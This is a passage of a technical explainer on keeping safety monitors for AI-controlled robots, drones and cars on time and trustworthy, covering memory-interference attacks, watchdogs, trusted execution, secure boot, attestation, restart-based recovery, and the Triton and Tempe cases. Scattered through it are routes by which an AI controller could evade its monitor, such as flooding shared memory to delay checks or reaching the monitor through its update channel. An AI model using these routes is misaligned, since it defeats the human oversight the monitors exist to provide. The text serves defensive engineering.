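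In the safety case for such a robot, the argument for the speed and distance limits could depend on the simple monitor alone, whatever network proposes the movements. The argument for hazards such as the metal bowl would be weaker, because it would depend on the learned monitor's measured error rates. Engineers measure those rates on a particular AI controller's proposals, so they would have to repeat the measurements after each update, since the new version may propose different movements.

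## Making sure the monitor runs on time

A monitor can make the right decision and still fail to prevent a collision because it makes the decision too late. The robot driving towards a wall at 1.5 m/s needs 0.71 metres to stop when the total delay before braking is 0.1 seconds. If the delay grows to 1.0 second, it needs

1.5 × 1.0 + 0.5625 = 2.06 metres.

A monitor that assumes the shorter delay waits until the wall is 0.71 metres away to trigger the brakes. If the actual delay is longer, the robot hits the wall at full speed less than half a second later, before the brakes take hold. Memory protection can't prevent this, because no one has altered the monitor's code. The designer therefore has to know the longest delay that can occur and make sure the AI controller can't lengthen it.

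### How one program slows another

A processor core runs one program at a time, so a monitor that shares a core with the AI controller may have to wait for the controller. Interrupts add to the delay, because when a camera image or network message arrives, the monitor's core may run that device's handler first.

Memory access can still delay a monitor that has its own core. Each core has a small private cache, a fast memory for recently used data, and several cores usually share a larger one. When the AI controller loads data into the shared cache, the cache makes room by discarding older data, which may include the monitor's obstacle readings. The monitor must then fetch them from main memory, which can take hundreds of processor cycles instead of a few.

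The shared cache can also stop responding altogether. *Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore* (Bechtel and Yun, 2019) explains that the cache keeps a short list of the data it is waiting for and a small buffer of changed data not yet written back to memory. When either fills up, the cache blocks every request from every core, even for data it already contains.

Main memory has limited bandwidth, which the processor cores share with graphics processors and other accelerators. Image processors and USB controllers add bursts of direct memory access, which the hardware often serves first, according to *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026). Programs that control the robot then have to wait for memory access.

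Neural networks read heavily from memory because their weights, the numbers learned in training, are far too large to fit in the caches. A language model typically rereads all its weights for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. *Ripple* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) reports 15.2 gigabytes per token for Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model. Typical robot tasks such as mapping nearby obstacles move at most 1.6 gigabytes per run. Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small computer whose processor and graphics processor share one memory, can move at most 273 gigabytes per second, so reading Qwen3-8B's weights for one token takes at least 56 milliseconds.

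The graphics processor can also have thousands of memory requests waiting at once, which crowd out the few from the cores. While a language model was running on the DGX Spark, a group of robot tasks on the cores ran 1.7 to 2.5 times slower. The same tasks didn't slow down on a server whose graphics processor had its own memory. Confining the model to 8 of the 48 units in the Spark's graphics processor helped very little.

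### A slowdown of 346 times

The interference in Zhang and Ma's work came from a language model running normally. Bechtel and Yun measured how much worse interference becomes when software is designed to cause it. They gave a test program its own core on a four-core computer and used the other three cores to run programs that wrote heavily to memory. These programs had no special privileges and could not access the test program's memory.

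On a Raspberry Pi 3, the test program took up to 346 times as long as it did alone. It did little but read from the shared cache, so this is close to a worst case. More realistic image-processing programs ran up to 81 times slower on the same board, up to 32 times slower on an Odroid C2, and up to 8 times slower on the larger cores of an Odroid XU4. The older Raspberry Pi 2 showed no significant slowdown in the first test, so designers have to measure the chip they plan to use.

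Simulations suggested that the buffer for writing data back to memory was a source of the slowdown. A larger buffer reduced the slowdown, while hardware that loads data in advance made it worse by sending the cache more requests.

A monitor that normally takes 5 milliseconds to process a laser scan would need 0.4 seconds if it slowed down by a factor of 81, and the robot would travel 60 centimetres in that time. But the slowdown depends on how much data the program uses. On the Raspberry Pi 3, programs whose data mostly fitted into a core's private cache slowed down by a factor of at most 5.4. A small monitor is therefore easier to keep on time and to analyse, although its sensor readings must still come through main memory.

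### Reserved cores and fixed priorities

If the designer reserves a core for the monitor and directs other devices' interrupts to other cores, the monitor no longer has to wait for a turn on the processor. On a four-core computer, this takes up a quarter of the processor, and the reserved core may sit idle most of the time. It doesn't limit delays in the memory system, which slowed Bechtel and Yun's test program even though the program had its own core.

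If a core is too expensive to reserve, the designer can give the monitor a higher fixed priority than the AI controller, so that the monitor runs first whenever both are ready. Engineers can then calculate the monitor's longest response time R. Let C be the time the monitor needs for its own calculation, and B the longest time that a less urgent program can hold it up. Suppose that each more urgent program j, such as a sensor driver, runs for a time C_j once every T_j. The textbook formula is

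R = C + B + Σ ⌈R/T_j⌉ × C_j,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. R appears on both sides because a longer wait leaves time for the urgent programs to run again.

Suppose a monitor needs 2 milliseconds to run and can be held up for 1 millisecond, and a sensor driver runs for 1 millisecond in every 5. The driver runs once before the monitor finishes, so the monitor's response time R is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 milliseconds. If memory interference makes all of this code 2.5 times slower, as in Zhang and Ma's worst case, the driver runs three times before the monitor finishes, and R becomes 5 + 2.5 + 7.5 = 15 milliseconds, almost four times as long. A priority scheme therefore guarantees a deadline only if the engineers measured C, B and C_j under the worst interference.

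The time an urgent task spends waiting for a lock held by a less urgent one is easy to underestimate. In 1997 the computer on the Mars Pathfinder lander kept resetting itself because a weather task held a lock that a much more urgent task needed, while medium-priority tasks kept the weather task from finishing. The engineers fixed this with a setting that temporarily raises the priority of whichever task holds the lock. A monitor and an AI controller that share a lock on a map of obstacles could have the same problem.

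### Dividing the cache and limiting memory traffic

Cache partitioning gives the monitor a part of the shared cache that other cores can't fill. This limits how much of the monitor's data they can push out, but leaves each core with less cache. Pradhan, Ottaviano and colleagues (2025) tested the partitioning hardware in three ARM-based chips, including Nvidia's Orin, in *Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time*. Partitioning usually reduced interference. On a Rockchip RK3568, for example, a program that tracks objects in video ran 1.28 times slower while another core read heavily from memory, but only 1.08 times slower when the two cores each had half the cache.

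Some partitions made the slowdown worse. When the other core wrote heavily instead, the tracking program ran 1.59 times slower without partitions and 2.8 times slower with a quarter of the cache to itself. That quarter was probably too small for the program's data, so the program had to use the busy main memory more often.

Partitioning also doesn't stop the cache from blocking. In Bechtel and Yun's test, partitioning cut the test program's cache miss rate from 20.25% to 0.32%, but the program ran almost as slowly as before because the cores still shared the cache's internal buffers. Seven of their eight more realistic programs slowed down more with partitioning than without it.

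The partition settings also need protection. Pradhan and colleagues changed their boards' firmware so that Linux could set the partitions, which was convenient for an experiment. But if a robot's AI controller ran under that Linux system, an attacker who took over the kernel could take away the monitor's share of the cache.

A memory-bandwidth limit restricts how much memory traffic each core may cause. MemGuard, an addition to the Linux kernel, uses a counter in the processor to track each core's memory accesses over a short period, such as a millisecond. A core that uses up its allowance must wait until the next period. Bechtel and Yun added a separate, lower limit for writes, because writes had caused most of the slowdown. Limiting writes to 100 megabytes per second on each of the other cores reduced the slowdown of their test program from 345 times to 1.34 times, and a limit of 50 megabytes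 per second reduced it to 1.2 times.

These limits slow most ordinary programs only slightly, because such programs rarely write that much. If interference concentrates on one section of the cache, a designer can limit only the traffic that goes to that section. *Per-Bank Bandwidth Regulation of Shared Last-Level Cache for Real-Time Systems* (2024) reports that the restricted programs run up to 3.66 times faster this way than under a limit on all their traffic.

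A large neural network would slow down much more. At 500 megabytes per second, the reading limit in some of Bechtel and Yun's tests, loading the weights of Qwen3-8B for one token would take 30 seconds. MemGuard also counts only the traffic of processor cores, while such a model usually runs on the graphics processor. On the DGX Spark, the designer can't measure the traffic because software can't access counters for it.

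Zhang and Ma's system, Ripple, splits the model's calculation into layers whose memory traffic is known in advance. It starts the next group of layers only if every robot task on the cores can still meet its deadline despite the extra delay. In all four combinations of tasks and models, Ripple kept each task's share of missed deadlines below the 2% target. Pausing the model whenever a robot task was running worked badly because the pause took effect only after the model had finished its current pass. In one test, the worst-affected task still missed 84.8% of its deadlines.

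Ripple is a good way to keep a well-behaved model from disturbing a robot, but it isn't enough to protect a monitor. A monitor that runs ten times a second and misses 2% of its deadlines is late about twelve times a minute. Ripple also relies on changes to the software that runs the model, so an AI controller that could modify that software could bypass the scheduling.

### Watchdogs

These measures are meant to keep the monitor on time. If they fail, a watchdog limits the harm. This hardware timer counts down and triggers a fixed action at zero, such as cutting the motor power. The monitor restarts the countdown after each check. If the monitor crashes or falls too far behind, the countdown reaches zero and the timer triggers the action without relying on software.

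The timeout has to be longer than the longest normal gap between two finished checks. If the monitor starts a check every 100 milliseconds and each check takes between 4 and 15 milliseconds, that gap can reach 111 milliseconds. A timeout of 120 milliseconds would leave a small margin. At 1.5 m/s, the robot travels 18 centimetres in 120 milliseconds, and the designer has to include this in the stopping distance. A timeout below 111 milliseconds would reduce that distance by a few centimetres but could stop the robot unnecessarily when a slow check followed a fast one.

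The monitor should restart the watchdog's countdown only after it has finished a check with fresh sensor readings. If a separate timer routine restarts the countdown, it will keep doing so even when the check is stuck in a loop. The AI controller must not have access to the watchdog's registers, or it could restart the countdown itself or switch the watchdog off.

### A drone that survived its own software

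*A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2018) combines several of these defences on a quadcopter with a Raspberry Pi 3, the board that had the 346-fold slowdown. Its framework, ContainerDrone, follows the Simplex architecture. The untrusted flight controller runs in a container, a set of restrictions that the Linux kernel places on a group of programs. The safety controller and the monitor run outside it, on the host system.

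The container may use only one of the four cores and can't raise its own priority. MemGuard limits its memory traffic. The container has no direct access to sensors or motors, and instead exchanges messages with the host over an internal network connection. The monitor switches to the safety controller if the container's motor commands stop arriving for too long or the drone's tilt or heading is too far from its target.

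Chen and colleagues attacked the drone from inside the container during indoor flights:

| What the attack did | What happened in flight |
|---|---|
| Used up memory bandwidth, with MemGuard off | The drone began to drift at once and soon crashed |
| Used up memory bandwidth, with MemGuard on | The drone swayed briefly, then steadied itself |
| Flooded the connection to the host with messages | The drone flew in widening circles until the monitor switched controllers, then steadied itself |
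| Shut down the flight controller in the container | The monitor noticed the missing commands and switched to the safety controller |

In the first crash, the attack was the only program in the container, so the drone must have been flying on the trusted controller outside it. The attack brought the drone down without accessing that controller's memory or running on its cores.

Only the memory attack has a comparison flight without protection. Chen and colleagues also configured the limits on processor use but didn't test them in flight. The container used little processor time. Without it, the four cores were idle 95% to 99% of the time, and adding it lowered this by one percentage point on one core. With a virtual machine instead, they were idle only 77% to 86% of the time. This comparison overstates the container's advantage, because the virtual machine emulated an older processor in software,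 and a hypervisor that uses the processor's own virtualisation features would need less processor time. The figures also leave out any slowdown that MemGuard causes in the container.

Containers avoid this overhead by sharing the host's kernel, but the design depends on an attacker being unable to break out of one. A flaw in the Linux kernel could therefore expose the safety controller. Chen and colleagues recommend a verified operating system for the host, but at the time they knew of no autopilot hardware that worked with one.

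### Why a trusted execution environment can still be late

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that runs code the ordinary operating system can't read or change. Many are built on ARM's TrustZone. Such an environment looks like a good place for a monitor, since even an attacker with full control of Linux couldn't read the monitor's memory or alter its limits.

Protecting a monitor's secrecy and integrity doesn't guarantee it processor time. In many designs, Linux still decides when the monitor runs, so a compromised Linux could run it late or never. Habeeb and Chen (2026) point out in *Ringmaster* that environments offering protected programs the full services of Linux, such as files and networking, rely completely on Linux for scheduling and memory. Other designs guarantee processor time but offer few services.

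RT-TEE, a system from Washington University in St. Louis, belongs to the second group. Chenyang Lu, one of its developers, explains in WashU's *Zhang lab takes on cyber-physical system hackers* (2022) that real-time guarantees traditionally come from a scheduler in the operating system, which an attacker may have compromised. RT-TEE therefore does not rely on Linux for this scheduling. In *Demo* (2023), Wang, Li and colleagues list the three hardware features it needs: a way to isolate memory and devices across the whole system, a secure timer that takes the processor back from untrusted software, and a clock that no software can change.

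The scheduler has two layers. The upper layer divides processor time between the trusted and untrusted sides, and a lower scheduler on each side divides that side's share among its programs. The complicated scheduler on the Linux side stays outside the trusted computing base because it can waste only its own side's time.

RT-TEE also has two monitors for devices. One checks the device addresses and values a program uses, and the other stops untrusted programs from occupying a device for too long. To keep the trusted drivers small, RT-TEE records the messages that a full driver sends to a device and later replays them.

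Wang and colleagues demonstrated RT-TEE with an attack that halves the processor's speed. The flight software still gets its usual share of processor time, but can do only half as much work in it. In a simulation using sensor data recorded in a machine hall, a drone with an ordinary trusted execution environment strayed more than three metres from its path, enough to hit the machinery. RT-TEE blocked the speed change while critical tasks were running, and the drone's deviation from its path stayed small. This result comes from one attack in a simulation, although the 2022 evaluation also included a real quadcopter.

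Habeeb and Chen's Ringmaster aims to give protected programs both guaranteed time to run and access to Linux services. A protected program puts its request in a shared queue and keeps running without waiting for a reply. On their drone, the protected software can send flight logs through Linux but keeps a direct connection to the autopilot. The drone remains stable if Linux stops responding. Data throughput was at most 3% lower than for ordinary programs.

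Ringmaster doesn't address competition for caches and memory bandwidth, which Habeeb and Chen leave to other methods. A monitor running under Ringmaster would get the processor on time but might still run slowly. Trusted code that can't be interrupted may also delay the clock ticks that a real-time operating system depends on. *Resolving Conflicts Between RTOS Timekeeping and Uninterruptable Trusted Computing* (2026) addresses this conflict.

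### What to do when the monitor misses a deadline

A slow ground robot can stop by default when a check is late. A watchdog cuts the motor power, the brakes engage, and the operator loses some time. If this happens too often, the designer can leave room for one missed check. With a check every 0.1 seconds, this raises the total delay in the formula from 0.1 to 0.2 seconds and the stopping distance from 0.71 to 0.86 metres. The robot then has to brake 15 centimetres earlier for every wall, but one missed check no longer stops it.

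An abrupt stop on a motorway is itself dangerous. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s brakes hard because its monitor was late, and another car is following 30 metres behind at the same speed. If the second driver needs 1.5 seconds to react and both cars brake equally hard, the second car needs a gap of 45 metres to avoid a collision. The first car should therefore slow down gradually and leave the lane if it can. This requires a fallback controller that can detect lane markings and other vehicles, and that keeps running when the main computer is late.

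An aircraft in flight can't default to stopping. ContainerDrone handles a late flight controller by having the safety controller take over, but this works only if the host system runs on time. If the host is late too, a watchdog that restarts it won't help, because Linux usually takes several seconds to start and a quadcopter can tip over in much less time. The watchdog would instead have to connect the rotors to a second processor that is already running and tracking the aircraft's tilt.

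If the monitor runs late and there is no second processor, a designer might let the AI controller keep flying unmonitored for a moment, since that is probably safer than cutting power to the rotors. This is defensible only if the AI controller can't cause the delay. Otherwise it could avoid being monitored by keeping the memory busy.

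## Keeping the monitor trustworthy over years of service

A warehouse robot or a car may stay in service for ten or fifteen years. During that time, technicians replace parts, the manufacturer sends updates, and the owner may get tired of false alarms. All of these people can change the monitor without breaking through its isolation, and so can an attacker who takes over their tools.

### Secure boot

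Secure boot makes a machine start only software that its manufacturer has approved. The manufacturer generates a private key that signs software and a matching public key that checks the signatures. The factory records a fingerprint of the public key in the robot's main chip by burning fuses, which nobody can restore. The chip also contains a short program, the boot ROM, that nobody can change after manufacture.

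Each time the robot starts, its software loads in a fixed order, much as in the *Governable AI* gateway:

- The boot ROM reads the next program, the boot loader, from storage and checks the manufacturer's signature on it.
- The boot loader checks the kernel or hypervisor in the same way before running it.
- The kernel checks the monitor, the fallback controller and their settings.
- The monitor starts and switches on power to the motors.

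If any check fails, the startup sequence stops and the robot can't move. A drone whose computer restarts in flight has to finish starting up, so it needs a second approved copy of the software in write-protected memory.

The signatures have to cover the settings as well as the programs. Otherwise, someone could raise the speed limit from 1 m/s to 10 m/s without changing the monitor's code. Someone could also reinstall an old version of the monitor with a known flaw, because its signature is still valid. To prevent this, many chips contain a counter that can only go up, and they reject any release with a number below it.

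Factory mistakes can undermine all of this. If the factory leaves a debugging connector active, anyone who opens the robot's casing may be able to bypass the checks. A stolen private key is worse, because the thief can sign a monitor that permits everything, and every robot of that model will accept it.

### Attestation

Secure boot doesn't tell anyone outside the robot what the robot is running. Attestation does, by producing cryptographic evidence that a distant server can check. During start-up, each program computes the fingerprint of the next one and adds it to a running record in a protected chip:

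m_new = H(m_old, H(program)).

H computes the fingerprint, and m is the record. An altered program can't remove its own fingerprint, because the previous program records it before the altered one starts.

To check the robot, the server sends a random number. The chip signs this number together with the record, using a key that never leaves the chip. The server then checks the signature, compares the record with a list of approved values, and confirms that the reply contains the number it just sent. Without the random number, an attacker could replay a reply from before the attack. A warehouse could run this check before every shift and use only the robots that pass.

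The record describes the software as it was at start-up, so it stays the same if an attacker exploits a memory error an hour later. *ARI* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) therefore attests what the software does while it runs. It defines real-time mission execution integrity as the property that a vehicle carried out its mission correctly and on time.

Recording every step would slow the vehicle's control loops too much. ARI divides the software into compartments and lets engineers choose how much detail to record in each. In a delivery robot, they might record the monitor and motor driver in detail and the map display hardly at all. ARI also recovers timing information through re-execution, to reduce its effect on the vehicle's response times. Wang and colleagues evaluated a prototype on five platforms and studied its usability with 21 developers of differing skill.

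Such evidence is most useful after the fact. If evidence that the monitor skipped a check reaches a server a minute later, the server can withdraw the robot from service, but a collision may already have happened. Like the pendulum's timing check, the evidence also doesn't reveal bad decisions by unaltered software.

### Restarting before an attacker can cause an accident

Some attacks will escape every check. In *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017) assume that attackers will get in, and restart the computer so often that attackers never have time to cause an accident. This works because machines have inertia, so even someone with complete control of one needs time to crash it. The same team presented the idea at a conference in *Guaranteed Physical Security with Restart-Based Design for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018).

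After each restart, the computer loads its original software from read-only memory and keeps its network and debugging connections closed. While the fallback controller steadies the machine, another program calculates how long the machine would stay safe if an attacker took over as soon as the connections opened. The computer sets a separate hardware timer to this duration, opens the connections and starts the main controller. When the time runs out, the timer triggers the computer's restart pin. The timer can be set only once after each restart, so an attacker can't postpone the next one.

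Let δ be the time until the next restart and T_r the time the reboot takes. The calculation uses the same Reach sets as the Simplex switching rule, but allows for any command to the motors. It requires that

Reach(x, t) ⊆ Safe for every t ≤ δ + T_r.

The fallback controller must also be able to return the machine to the recoverable set without an accident, from any state it might be in when the reboot ends. The reboot is dangerous because the motors keep following the last command they received.

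Suppose a robot is standing 5 metres from a wall and can accelerate at 1 m/s² and brake at 2 m/s². If an attacker accelerates it towards the wall for t seconds, the robot covers t²/2 metres and then needs another t²/4 metres to stop. The total reaches 5 metres when t is about 2.6 seconds. If rebooting takes 0.4 seconds, the restart must begin within about 2.2 seconds. A computer that takes three seconds to reboot could not use this method at that distance. In such cases the connections stay closed, and the fallback controller moves the machine away from danger until there is time for a safe restart.

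Abdi and colleagues tried the method on a laboratory helicopter with two motors and on a simulated warehouse heating and cooling system.

| Test system | Longest safe time until the next restart | Reboot time | Share of time the main controller could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory helicopter | 1.23 seconds | 0.39 seconds | 64.3% |
| Warehouse temperature | 6,235 seconds (about 1 hour 44 minutes) | 10 seconds (assumed) | 99.9% |

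In the harshest test, a malicious program turned off the helicopter's motors as soon as the connections opened after each restart. The helicopter never hit the surface below it, but it made no progress because it spent most of its time rebooting or recovering. In the warehouse test, the attacker turned on both heaters while it was 45°C outside. The computer restarted before the room passed its 30°C limit, and the fallback controller cooled the room again.

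The guarantee holds whatever the main controller commands, so it also covers a neural network that makes bad decisions without being attacked. The same network returns after each restart, but it never has enough time to cause an accident. A related design in *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart*, by Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues, explicitly allows for unverified controllers such as neural networks. But frequent restarts are impractical with large networks because their weights take too long to load. Qwen3-8B has 15.2 gigabytes of weights, which take about five seconds to load from storage that reads 3 gigabytes per second. A designer would therefore put the monitor on its own computer and restart only that computer often.

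### What restarts can't remove

A restart helps only if the stored software hasn't been tampered with. Hounsinou, Banerjee and colleagues (2021), in *Enabling Secure Boot for Real-Time Restart-Based Cyber-Physical Systems*, point out that earlier restart designs can't stop an attacker from modifying the operating system or the application so that the attack survives a reboot. Abdi and colleagues rule this out by assuming read-only storage, but their prototype loaded its software from flash memory, which programs can usually rewrite unless the designer blocks it. Secure boot guards against such tampering by checking the stored software at every restart.

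A restart also leaves the vulnerability in place, so the attacker can use it again. *YOLO*, a similar design, resets the computer every few seconds and changes the software slightly each time, which makes the same attack harder to repeat. It relies on inertia to keep the machine safe during the resets.

If the computer restarts only after a crash, it stays corrupted until the attack causes one, as *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (2022) explains. A careful attacker can avoid crashing it. Restarting the computer on a timer limits the corrupted period to the interval between restarts.

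Some engineers might restart on a fixed schedule without calculating a safe time. If an attacker has a 1% chance of causing damage within each interval and starts afresh after each restart, the cumulative chance of damage reaches 63% after 100 intervals. That may still be a large improvement if most attacks take longer than one interval. But Abdi and colleagues give an example in which restarting makes damage more likely for a time, because an attack tends to succeed either soon after the start or much later, and each restart gives the attacker another early chance.

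*Preserving Physical Safety Under Cyber Attacks* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a later version of the design that replaces most restarts with ARM's TrustZone. The safety calculation and the fallback controller run in the secure part of the processor, which interrupts the untrusted part whenever they need to run. As a result, the region in which the laboratory helicopter could manoeuvre grew by 234%. However, an attacker who takes over the untrusted part stays there and can ruin the mission, though not cause an accident. The paper therefore suggests occasional restarts, either at random times or after an intrusion is detected.

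### Gecko and recovery in milliseconds

Restarting takes too long for some machines. In *Software Availability Protection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Li, Wang and Zhang measured a full reboot of the Jackal, a small wheeled robot, at 87.3 seconds and a restart of its control program alone at 3.56 seconds. The robot could go only about 0.2 seconds without control before it strayed more than 0.4 metres from its path.

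The Gecko system repairs a program after an attack while the computer keeps running. It divides the program into compartments and saves a clean copy of its memory just after start-up. When a detector reports an attack, Gecko traces it to the compartment that received the harmful input. It replaces that compartment with a simpler substitute, so the attacker can't use the same flaw again, and restores the clean memory. Recalibrating sensors can take several seconds, so Gecko prevents the software from changing the sensors' configuration after start-up.

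| Machine | Type of test | Recovery time | Slowdown in normal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArduPilot drone | Simulation | 15.1 ms | 8.28% |
| Jackal wheeled robot | Simulation | 35.4 ms | 7.52% |
| OpenManipulator X arm | Real arm | 8.71 ms | 7.97% |

During recovery, 4 of the drone's 39 tasks and 1 of the wheeled robot's 6 missed a deadline, each once. The attack pushed the drone an average of 40 metres off its path without Gecko, but had no effect on how well it followed the path when Gecko was running. On the real arm, the attack drove the joints so hard that the arm slammed into the table. Gecko blocked the illegal memory writes and returned the arm to its starting position.

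Gecko needs a detector that recognises the attack, whereas the restart timer needs none. Gecko also relies on the operating system being uncompromised. Restoring the memory from just after start-up can be dangerous, for instance if it resets a flying drone's stored altitude to zero, so the substitute compartment has to correct such errors.

Losing a sensor is harder to handle than losing a user interface. When Li and colleagues disabled the drone's motion sensor, the standard substitute could not complete the mission. A special substitute did, by replaying sensor data from an earlier normal flight. This worked in a simulation, but recorded data doesn't reflect the drone's current motion, such as a tilt caused by a gust of wind. A tested fallback controller with its own sensor would be safer.

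### Triton

In 2017, attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers, made by Schneider Electric, were separate from the ordinary control system and could shut the plant down if a process became dangerous. FireEye, the security company that investigated, reported in December that the attackers had gained access to an engineering workstation used to program the controllers. From there they installed malware, later called Triton, that could change how the controllers worked.

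The US Department of Justice later charged an employee of a Russian defence ministry institute, alleging that the attackers designed the malware to make the safety system operate unsafely while appearing normal. Instead, the malware caused a fault, and the safety controllers shut the plant down twice. FireEye found that redundant processors in a controller had compared their program code and detected a mismatch.

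Each controller had a physical key switch that had to be in the programming position before anyone could install new code. According to Schneider Electric, the switch was in that position during the attack. The US Department of Homeland Security found that, once installed, the malware could work with the key in any position.

The plant already had the separate safety hardware that standards call for, but the attackers bypassed the separation through maintenance access. The controllers responded to a mismatch by shutting the plant down, which prevented harm partly because the attackers had made a mistake and partly because a shutdown was safe.

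### The emergency brakes in Tempe

In Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, an experimental automated car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. No attacker was involved. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes three restrictions on emergency braking:

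- Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber had chosen this arrangement and Volvo had made it possible. Both companies considered the systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit had no rule for choosing between competing commands.
- When Uber's system detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the person in the driver's seat took over. Uber wanted to prevent extreme manoeuvres after false alarms.
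- After that second, the system braked hard only if it could still avoid the collision within set limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed down gradually, although hard braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its classification kept switching between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each change erased the record of her movement. It detected the emergency with 1.2 seconds left, and the one-second suppression used up most of that time. The car travelled about 19 metres during that second and hit her at 39 miles per hour.

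The braking limits would have been a problem even without the suppression. Uber's system limited braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s² per second. Reaching full permitted braking therefore took 1.4 seconds, longer than the 1.2 seconds that remained before impact. After the crash, Uber raised the second limit to 20 m/s² per second, which shortened the build-up to 0.35 seconds.

The operator in the driver's seat was the only remaining fallback. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked up about one second before the impact. The system had not alerted her when it began to suppress braking. The NTSB identified her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

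Volvo simulated how its own emergency braking system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movement. The system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The real result might have been worse, because the simulation assumed perfect sensors and the car was travelling slightly faster than 43 miles per hour, the highest speed at which Volvo's system could respond to pedestrians. But even a partial reduction in speed could have mattered.

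By December 2018, Uber had changed its radar frequency, agreed with Volvo on which braking command takes priority, and stopped suppressing emergency braking. The two systems could now run together. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, although it had lowered its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour.

Before the crash, turning on the automated driving system had turned off the independent brake. Under execution separation, the automated system must not be able to drive unless the independent brake is working.

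### Who may update, configure or disable the monitor

Attackers can alter a safety system, as in the Triton attack, or its owner can turn it off, as Uber did. Secure boot doesn't prevent an owner from doing this, because it accepts any file the manufacturer signs, including one that disables emergency braking. Attestation can reveal a disabled monitor if the record includes the monitor's settings and someone independent of the owner checks it. Reducing false alarms also helps, since they give owners a reason to disable the monitor.

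The AI controller should have no authority over the monitor, even indirectly. If the model that drives the robot also writes the monitor's updates, its mistakes can reach the monitor through the signed update channel. People who understand the monitor have to review those updates, which is another reason to keep its code short.

Abdi and colleagues allow updates to the stored software only when the machine is out of operation and a technician has physical access. This blocks remote attackers but delays software fixes. At 15 minutes per robot, updating 10,000 robots takes 2,500 technician hours. Updates sent by radio reach all of them in a day, but an attacker with a stolen signing key could send a malicious update just as quickly. A manufacturer can reduce this risk by requiring two people to sign each update with separate keys and by updating a hundred robots first. Each robot should also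 be parked during its update.

A warehouse owner knows about local conditions that the manufacturer doesn't, such as wet floors. The manufacturer can sign a range of speed limits, say 0.3 to 1 m/s, and let the owner choose one within it. Anyone on site might be allowed to lower the limit, but raising it above the range would need a new signature. However, a lower limit isn't always safer on a motorway, and an attacker who can lower limits can stop a whole fleet.

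Repairs sometimes require a technician to move the robot without the normal checks. A physical key can permit this at very low speed for a few minutes, after which the monitor takes over again. People leave such keys in the wrong position, as happened in the Triton attack, so the robot should block its AI controller from running while the key is turned and record each use.

Repairs and wear also change the machine that the monitor is supposed to protect. Suppose worn brakes slow the robot at 1.5 m/s² instead of 2 m/s². A monitor with the old value still orders braking 0.71 metres from the wall, and the robot hits the wall at 0.75 m/s. Secure boot and attestation do not detect this, because the software and settings are still what the manufacturer approved. A short braking test at the start of each shift would reveal the problem.

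An owner who benefits from disabling a monitor should not be able to make that decision alone. At the time of the crash, Uber's group had no safety division and no manager responsible solely for assessing the risks of testing. It later created a safety department independent of the development and testing teams. Arizona required no application for tests with a person in the car, and the federal safety self-assessment was voluntary. A letter from NHTSA (2020), the US road safety regulator, records the NTSB's recommendation that NHTSA make the self-assessment mandatory for companies testing automated driving systems.

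Outside approval can delay an urgent repair to the monitor. If an update makes cars brake for shadows, the manufacturer should be able to return to the previous approved version at once. The counter that blocks old versions would normally prevent this, so the manufacturer has to release the old software again under a new version number.

### Guarding the monitor

A monitor with more privilege than the AI controller can do more harm when it fails. An attacker who takes it over may control the brakes and steering, and no other component can overrule the monitor. Critics can fairly call it a single point of failure. They can also argue that it needs a second monitor to guard it, and that the second would need a third for the same reason.

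The harm an attacker can do by compromising the monitor depends on what the monitor can control. If it can only refuse commands on a robot that is safe when stopped, disabling it leaves the robot about as dangerous as it would be with no monitor, and making it refuse everything only stops the robot. A compromised monitor that can steer a car can cause accidents that the AI controller would not have caused, so designers should give the monitor no more control than the fallback needs.

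The chain of guards can end because each guard can be much simpler than the component it protects. A monitor has to account for speeds, distances and braking. The restart timer in the design by Abdi and colleagues only accepts one number, counts down and triggers one pin, and their prototype used a basic microcontroller for it. The boot ROM only has to check that the next program carries the right signature. Engineers can analyse such parts completely, and a remote attacker cannot change them if they have no network connection and no way to accept new software.

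Manufacturers cannot repair flaws in parts that nobody can change. In 2019 a researcher published a flaw in the boot ROM of many iPhone models, and Apple could not correct it in phones it had already sold. Exploiting the flaw required a cable connection to the phone, so physical protection still limited the damage. A robot maker whose chips had a similar flaw would have to replace them or keep people away from the robots' connectors.

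A timer can also fail to restart the computer when needed. If each timer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing this way, the chance that two independent timers both fail is 1 in a million. But either timer can also restart the computer at the wrong moment, so adding the second makes unwanted restarts about twice as likely. A drone's designer has to make sure the aircraft can survive one.

These small parts can guarantee only that the approved monitor is running. Like seL4, they protect a speed limit even if it is wrong, and only the people who write, test and sign the monitor can correct the error.
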